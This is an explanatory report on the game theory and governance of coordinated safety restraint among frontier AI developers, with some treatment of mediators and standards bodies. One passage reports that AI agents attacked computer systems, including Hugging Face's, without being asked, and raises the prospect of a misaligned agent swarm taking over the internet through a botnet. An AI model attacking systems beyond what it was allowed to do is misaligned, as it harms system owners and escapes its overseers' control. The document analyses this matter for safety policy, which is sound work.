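# Can outside appeals and standards bodies get AI developers to accept coordinated safety restraint?

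## What restraint is being asked of AI developers, and who is asking?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of these companies exist, and they compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. In 2026, many of their employees, several of their chief executives and some members of the US Congress called for slower progress because they feared the models were improving faster than anyone could learn to secure and control them. Much of the debate is about coordinated restraint, in which two or more rival developers hold back training, internal use or release for safety reasons, on the understanding that the others will too.

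Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at 10 a.m. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Berkowitz left open whether the four meant the same thing by "slow".

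Developers have also said why they find it hard to slow down alone. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, according to a summary from Fudan University. In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused work on its most capable models in September at "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals kept comparable standards. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless held back alone for weeks at a time, so the difficulty seems to lie in a slowdown long enough for a company to lose its place to rivals.

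### Who is asking, and for how much

In their statement, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing frontier progress. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, so some of the people requesting outside help run the research that would have to slow down. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He also describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding regulation. Some legislators want much more than a slower pace. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As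 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, which can speed up each further round. He thinks it has been driving much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

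He wants pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research. So far, developers have voluntarily given up only a few weeks.

### The developers and the gap between them

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top places, in changing order. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, also train large general-purpose models.

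The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which is a common yardstick for AI models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead. Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 therefore gained two points between the reports, presumably because Epoch re-estimated its scores. That change is as large as the gap Lee found between the top two companies, so a gap that small is weak evidence of who is ahead.

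The order also depends on the test. Lee found that Astra led on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The lead changed again in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all released between the 9th and the 18th. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering.

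Index points are hard to convert into time, but companies that overtake one another within weeks are probably no more than a few months apart. If so, a six-week delay could erase much of a lead, and a company that alone waited a year would probably no longer be at the frontier. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. Mantell and Stewart judge the best of them equal in cybersecurity to the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

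### What a developer can hold back

A developer can postpone a training run. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and its alignment (roughly, how reliably it does what its developers intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, from the notes to Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some, though by no means all, of the lost time.

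A developer can also hold off on using a finished model inside the company. This matters more now that developers use their own models to help build the next ones. Anthropic has voluntarily introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and Amodei said the wait could lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The legislation he proposes might set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams.

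The most familiar thing for a developer to withhold is public release. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI offers the model only to security customers it has approved.

Limits on the rate of improvement itself are mostly still proposals. The most detailed are in *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under one plan, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The plan requires publication because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the safety share to advance capabilities would fund the work and then hand the results to its competitors,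 so it would have little reason to try. Another plan would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. According to the group's own modelling, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the computing shares while models are fairly weak, but would slow progress more once they are strong, which is when the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

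Postponing a release does not by itself slow development, though it is tempting to ask for because outsiders can see it far more easily than a postponed training run. A company that keeps a finished model from the public can still run it on its own servers, have it write code and carry out experiments, and start training its successor. The delay leaves the public knowing less about the company's progress and costs the company only some revenue.

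There is some evidence that developers' internal models are ahead of the ones they have released. In November, the same month it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI published a series of perplexity scores, which measure how well its models predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the series as showing that there was already a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Perplexity captures only pretraining, so the scores do not prove that OpenAI had a better finished product, but they suggest that a pause on releases would have allowed a good deal of progress to continue. The AI Futures Project therefore wants any pause to cover internal models.

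Withholding a model might still slow competitors. They can train weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice known as distillation, but only if they have access to the stronger models. mtslive's *America First* suggests that US developers could preserve their lead over foreign ones partly by slowing their public releases, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

### Appeals, promises and go-betweens

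A hypothetical case helps distinguish the outside parties. Two developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to start a large training run. Each would like three more months for safety work but expects the other to go ahead. Crane is an independent auditor that both trust.

A thousand scientists publish an open letter asking both companies to wait. This is an external appeal, a public request for restraint from people or bodies with no power to compel it. In response, Alder publicly promises to delay its training run by three months. The promise is a voluntary commitment because no law obliges Alder to make it. If Birch keeps training, Alder falls three months behind.

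Alder could protect itself with a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that takes effect only if named rivals do the same. If Birch refuses, Alder has lost nothing. But somebody has to check whether Birch is really holding back, and Birch will not want Alder's staff in its data centres. Anthropic came close to a conditional commitment in June, when it wrote, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably held back too. But Anthropic named no rivals, and "we expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than a promise.

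Crane can act as a mediator, a third party that helps rivals reach or keep an agreement. A mediator can carry information, propose terms or act on the rivals' behalf, but it has only the powers they give it. Alder and Birch each show Crane their training plans in confidence. Crane tells each company that the other is willing to wait, and proposes a common starting date. Either company can reject the date or withdraw Crane's access.

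If the two companies instead sign a contract to accept Crane's ruling on whether one of them trained early, and on the penalty, Crane becomes an arbitrator. Its decision then binds them whether they like it or not. Alder and Birch have given Crane new powers, but its staff and skills are the same as before.

A standards body, by contrast, writes shared technical or management rules. Here, the rules cover what counts as a large training run, how to measure a model's capability, and which records an auditor should inspect. Alder and Birch may ignore the rules until a law, a contract, an insurer or a large buyer requires them to comply.

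### Three answers to whether it can work

Some people think developers can largely arrange this restraint among themselves. Altman and Brockman propose in their essay that developers agree on common standards, which would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. Diario TI points out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* that they give governments no specific role. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a June report by OpenAI, which argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules.

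Others say that only law will suffice. Casar answered Amodei's November essay, "Laws are better", and Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's position is closer to theirs than his company's voluntary steps might suggest. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

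A third group regards coordinated restraint as unwise, self-serving or both. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar fear of China among US developers and policymakers. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to shape rules in their own favour.

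## Why do rival developers keep racing when they say they would rather slow down?

The usual explanation is that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. The name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately. Each can get a lighter sentence by betraying the other, but both would fare better if they both kept silent than if they both talked.

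Much of what developers say fits an assurance problem just as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance problem, each party holds back if it is confident that the others will, and races otherwise. The difference matters to outsiders because reassurance can solve an assurance problem but not a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

The two invented developers, Alder and Birch, have symmetric payoffs in both games, and Alder's might look like this. The numbers are made up and stand for everything a company cares about, including its profits and the risk of a disaster.

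| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alder races, Birch holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| Alder holds back, Birch races | 0 | 0 |

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Alder should race. If Birch holds back, racing gets Alder 5 instead of 3. If Birch races, racing gets Alder 1 instead of 0. Birch reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 when both could have had 3. Alder can sincerely say it would rather they both slowed down than both raced, since 3 is better than 1, even though it would do best by racing while Birch holds back.

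Developers make this choice again with each new training run, though, and a company that cheats now can suffer for it later. Suppose Alder and Birch each hold back until one sees the other race, and then race forever, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

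δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So restraint can last if each company values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

This assumes that Birch finds out after one round. If Birch instead takes k rounds to find out, a delay called the detection lag, Alder collects 5 for k rounds before its payoff drops to 1, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. With a lag of three rounds, δ has to be at least about 0.79, and with six rounds about 0.89. Inspections and monitoring can help by shortening the lag, even if they don't make cheating less tempting in the round when it happens.

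The discount factor δ also depends on how likely a next round is. Suppose Alder values next round's payoff at 95% of this round's and sees a 10% chance that the race will end before then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is high enough to sustain restraint if cheating takes three rounds to detect, but not if it takes five. If Alder later sees a 25% chance that the race will end, δ falls to about 0.71, and restraint breaks down unless Birch can detect cheating within two rounds. If both companies know which round is the last, they won't cooperate in any round. Neither has anything to lose by racing in the last round, so both will race then. That means neither can be deterred from racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

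Many AI developers expect a decisive change within a few years, and the closer a company thinks it is to the end of the race, the less it has to lose from angering its rivals. Faster progress also makes a given lag more damaging. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a party has to respond once a rival breaks an agreement. In its appendix calculations, whenever a party has any time to respond at the start, it has less after 24 months. A party with a lead has more time, because a rival that is behind must first catch up.

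### Which game are developers in?

In the assurance problem, racing alone is worth less than holding back together, perhaps because the racer endangers itself too. Alder's decision now depends on the probability p that Birch will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Alder should therefore hold back only if p is at least 2/3. If p is 60%, Alder would expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it would race, even though both companies want the same outcome and each would hold back if it were sure the other would.

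Telling the games apart requires knowing what a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote two chief executives who answered roughly that question in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If their answers are taken at face value, both men described an assurance problem, in which each developer would hold back if it were sure the others would too.

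A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also say it would rather slow down, because it gains if that encourages its rivals to do so. The claim would be more convincing if the company gave something up to back it. For example, it could sign a conditional commitment that takes effect automatically once an auditor confirms that its rivals have stopped. What the company does after that confirmation would be stronger evidence. A developer that then speeds up is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that keeps holding back when it could safely cheat is probably in an assurance problem. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence either way, because they lasted only weeks and OpenAI, for one, did not know what its rivals were doing during its own pause.

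Outsiders with no power to compel anyone can do much more in the assurance problem than in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if Alder has proof that Birch is holding back, it still does better by racing, which gets it 5. An outsider would have to change the payoffs, for instance by fining a company more than 2 for racing, which usually requires a law or a contract. In the assurance problem, an auditor or mediator that both companies trust might raise Alder's confidence in Birch from 60% to 70%, which is enough to change Alder's decision. Outsiders can also help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only by shortening the detection lag or making punishment more certain.

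### Racing by skimping on safety

Both games take the payoffs as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such payoffs arise when teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

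A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and a win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

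According to the formula, teams take more risks when they have more rivals, because each is less likely to win and so bears less of the harm from its own recklessness. Less enmity makes every team more careful. A larger µ does too, because skill then counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones cut more corners, because they have more ground to make up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. It gives up just enough safety that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. A leader with a comfortable lead can therefore be completely safe, whereas one that is neck and neck with a rival gives up nearly all its precautions. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

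| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row here, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. More knowledge also usually increases the danger, but when enmity is low and skill counts for little (a small µ), making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

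Knowing rivals' progress is usually harmful in Armstrong's model, while quick detection sustains restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the models differ in what a party can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once. When they learn that a rival is close, they learn how much safety they must give up to compete, but they cannot punish or reward anyone. In the repeated dilemma, Alder and Birch can respond to what they see. An inspector might therefore do more good by confirming that each company is keeping the agreement than by publishing how close the two are.

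Faster detection of a rival's restraint can make a race worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop developing cannot start again, and neither can be sure that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that when trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, both might stop immediately or race forever. Faster detection can then make immediate stopping unstable at first, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

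### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong these incentives are among three competing developers. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the developers race. A common rule on how much computing power each may use for capability research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

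A developer that speeds up gets its reward sooner and improves its odds of beating the others to the prize, but it counts only its own share of the added danger. In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the added risk, and removing it first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That figure drops to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest also accounts for less of the gap if one first corrects for the danger each developer ignores. If one developer slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way.

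These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the contest at the level that would make racing developers spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore explains why developers would race that hard if they believed the danger was so great. Some of them may also think the danger is much smaller, in which case a smaller prize would be enough to keep them racing.

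If Gan is right about the prize, safety rules that don't limit how fast companies develop AI will not slow anyone down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on development speed. In the model, each company gains as much from speeding up after signing as it did before.

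### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem

A change in how dangerous people think AI is can turn one of the two games into the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows this with a model for RAND. In the model, two countries, such as the United States and China, rather than companies, race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks.

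Two countries racing to build AGI each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI. A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game in which both countries can settle on either pace, as in the assurance problem.

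Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2, each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The probability each must assign to the other holding back is the gain divided by c, which is 80% when c is 2 and 40% when c is 4. Convincing both countries that acceleration is more dangerous would first get them out of the prisoner's dilemma and then reduce the trust they need.

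Racing always remains possible in this model because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore gains no safety by slowing down. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and both earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular round and when the slower pace earns them a lot while they wait. In the example with c = 1, if each country must stick to one pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, holding back has to earn only about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 0.6 more. It's hard to see why a country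 would usually earn more by going slower than its rival. But if the countries can punish cheating and AGI still seems far off, cooperation only requires that both earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate, which is easier to imagine.

The RAND model simplifies a good deal by assuming that both countries assess the benefits and dangers in the same way and that AGI is certain to arrive. In practice, disagreement about the danger, c, is probably one of the main obstacles to restraint, because a country that thinks the danger is small still faces the prisoner's dilemma, whatever its rival believes.

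### Restraint out of self-interest

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down purely for the sake of their profits. In their model, each company can develop at any speed up to a maximum and can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than full-speed development. When the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The companies ignore the harm to everyone else, but restraint would be easier to sustain if they cared about it.

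A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh combine the risks from racing into a single figure, the effective hazard. The outcome depends on where it falls:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and no such equilibrium has two level companies pacing together forever.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
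- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower cutoff reflects what a company gains when both advance faster together, and the higher one reflects what it gains by advancing while its rival stands still. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9. Two level companies that pace together forever each get 0.40 in the model's units, compared with about 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep a self-interested company from slowing down first.

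Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so restraint requires no trust. Faster safety research also helps because it lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2.

When the danger is moderate, secrecy makes it harder for rivals to keep pacing their development. If companies see each other's models only on release, one that cheats can build a lead before the others react, so pacing survives only when the delay before they find out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, could reduce this delay. When the danger is low, even immediate disclosure would not make pacing stable.

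The same three-part pattern appears in a simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. A player who always develops unsafely against a safe one earns 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out its earnings. If players must stick to one approach, two unsafe players are the only stable pair when the risk of disaster is below 51.5%, and two safe players are the only stable pair above 92.1%. In between, both pairs are stable. These cutoffs are much higher than most people's estimates of the danger from AI, but they depend entirely on the game's payoffs, so the pattern is more trustworthy than any particular cutoff.

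### Is a pause always the worse choice?

The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* calls pausing a "robustly dominated" strategy, no matter how dangerous superintelligence might be. In game theory, a choice is dominated if another choice gives a better result whatever the rival does. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, a developer does better by racing than by pausing, whether or not its rival pauses.

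Cooperation can be sustained even if the race is certain to end, although the essay argues that it requires some chance of the game going on forever. A game with a 10% chance of ending each round will end eventually, but δ can still be as high as 0.9, well above the 0.5 that Alder and Birch need if they detect cheating after one round. The essay's stronger argument is that a developer could end the race on purpose by secretly reaching a level of capability that no rival can match. Nobody could punish it afterwards, so a grim trigger would not deter a developer that can win before its cheating is detected. This argument is sound if such a decisive lead is possible and a company can reach it unnoticed.

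The essay says that a company could probably hide research towards superintelligence, because it can look just like ordinary safety research. A commenter replied that inspectors could instead check that nobody builds very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author granted that hardware is easier to monitor but worried that better software could make a limit on computing power ineffective.

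The author also appeals to minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret when the probabilities are unknown. The worst regret from pausing is that a rival cheats and wins total control. The worst regret from cheating is getting caught and suffering sanctions or a military strike, which the author considers much less bad. But this leaves out the possibility that the cheater wins the race and loses control of what it has built, in which case, as the commenter pointed out, "the defector loses too". The author accepted that the prize would then be a lottery instead of a sure reward. This seems to me to undo the claim that cheating is the dominant choice, because a bad enough lottery is worth less than a shared pause.

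*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad losing control of superintelligence must be for two competing states to prefer pausing to racing. A safe win is worth 1, losing to the rival in a winner-takes-all race is worth 0, and losing control is worth −C to both states. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control if the racer wins, and pausing for safety carries none. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, racing is better whatever the rival does if C is below about 1.6, and pausing is better whatever the rival does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, the states have an assurance problem, in which each does better by pausing only if the rival also pauses.

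On these assumptions, a pause is dominated only if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would presumably put C far higher. But the thresholds depend on the 15% risk, which is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. With a 5% risk, the lower threshold would rise to about 2.9. The upper threshold would fall to about 5.2, because in this model a racer that takes less risk also gains less speed. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay by the same authors, also concedes that, judging by current investment, the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

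Rival developers may keep racing because they overestimate what they stand to gain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that at most one country can win, that it might not be the United States, and that the race could set off a war before anyone wins. They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who assume that China will race whatever happens are underestimating the chance that it would hold back, and may be racing for no good reason.

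### Could four chief executives simply agree?

The view at the other extreme is that Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who all endorsed a slower pace in September, could simply agree on one. There are only four of them, they say they want roughly the same thing, and they could hire people to work out the inspections. Their agreement could be enough if they face an assurance problem and it makes each of them sure enough that the others will comply. It would fail in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because each would still do better by breaking it.

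That gets harder as the group grows. Suppose one company racing is enough to spoil the restraint, and each executive is 90% sure that each rival will hold back, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 73%, which is above the two-thirds that Alder needed. If Meta must be included as a fourth, the chance falls to 66%, just below two-thirds. Including Chinese companies would lower it further, unless they were so far behind that their racing hardly mattered.

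The executives' freedom to slow down is also limited by their dependence on boards and investors, who have put in enormous sums partly because they expect rapid progress. Each executive may also believe that his own company would handle powerful AI more safely than the others. To someone who thinks that way, a rival's victory is not much better than a disaster. In Armstrong's model, this means that e is close to 1 and teams give up the most safety. Inspections could show such an executive that a rival was keeping its promise to slow down, but they would not make him any happier about that rival eventually winning.

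## What can a mediator do that rivals cannot do for themselves?

The chief executives who endorsed a slower pace could talk to one another directly, so a mediator is worth involving only if it can remove an obstacle that those talks would not.

The political scientist James Fearon described two such obstacles in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. States may still miss it because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. They may also reject a good settlement because neither can commit to keeping it.

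Developers face both obstacles. Alder knows how good its unreleased model is, and Birch does not. If they negotiate the terms of a pause, Alder can gain by claiming it would easily win a race, so Birch has little reason to believe the claim. If they do agree, each may expect the other to start training again in secret.

A third party can help with private information by carrying confidential messages or reporting its own findings. It can help with commitment by acting on the parties' behalf. It can also propose terms, which can help rivals who would accept several different agreements settle on the same one, although this removes neither of Fearon's obstacles.

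### Settling on one agreement

Suppose Alder and Birch would both accept any joint pause of between two and six months. Alder is ahead and wants a short one, Birch wants a long one, and each suspects a trick in whatever the other suggests. If Crane, the auditor they both trust, publicly proposes three months from 1 January, its proposal can become a focal point, an option that each side picks because it expects the other to pick it. Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Crane's terms have to stand out, even if they aren't the best available. If a second auditor proposed four months from 1 March, Alder and Birch could again be unsure which terms the other would pick.

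A focal point can also help in the assurance problem, by making Alder confident enough in Birch's restraint to hold back too, but it can't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

A mediator with money can do more by promising payments. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes a mediator whose only power is that everyone believes its promises to pay. Suppose Crane promises to pay each company in the assurance problem 3 if it holds back and its rival races. With the earlier payoffs, holding back now gets Alder 4 if Birch holds back and 3 if Birch races, while racing gets it 3 or 2. The same is true for Birch, so both companies hold back and Crane never has to pay.

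According to Tennenholtz, a mediator can bring about an outcome for free in this way only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, meaning no party could do better by changing its choice alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in the assurance problem but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where Crane would have to pay each company at least 2 in every round, even when both complied. Even the free version requires someone rich enough to compensate a developer for losing the race, and money is poor compensation if the rival's victory ends in disaster.

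### Telling a mediator what you would not tell a rival

A weak party in direct talks is tempted to bluff. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) modelled how much a confidential mediator can reduce that temptation. Two sides dispute something worth 1, and fighting reduces its value to θ. Each side is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and only that side knows which. If they fight, equally matched sides each expect half of what is left, while a strong side facing a weak one expects a larger share, p. They assume that pθ is more than a half, so a strong side would rather fight a weak one than split evenly.

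Take θ = 0.8, p = 0.75 and q = 0.4. A strong side then expects 0.6 from fighting a weak one and 0.4 from fighting another strong one. The formulas give these chances of a fight when each arrangement works as well as it can:

| Arrangement | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|
| Neither side reveals anything | 40% |
| One round of direct talks | 13.3% |
| Confidential mediation | 10% |
| Binding arbitration | 10% |

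An arbitrator would give a strong side 0.575 against a weak one. A mediator can't get that accepted, because a strong side that knew its opponent was weak would fight for 0.6. The mediator instead proposes 0.6 three-quarters of the time and an even split otherwise, which also averages 0.575. A strong side accepts the even split because the mediator also proposes it to some pairs of strong sides, so it can't tell which kind of opponent it has. In this example, its opponent is then equally likely to be strong or weak, so fighting would get it 0.5 on average, the same as the even split.

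Weak sides need a reason not to claim they are strong. The mediator provides one by sometimes walking away when both sides claim to be strong, which leaves them to fight. A weak side that admits its weakness when facing a strong one always gets the smaller share in direct talks, but sometimes gets an even split through the mediator. Bluffing is therefore more tempting in direct talks, so those talks must break down more often to deter it. When both sides claim to be strong, direct talks end in a fight 83% of the time, compared with 62.5% under the mediator.

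Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator does as well as the best arbitrator throughout their model. Mediation works better than direct talks when fighting is very destructive, or when strong sides are neither very common nor very rare.

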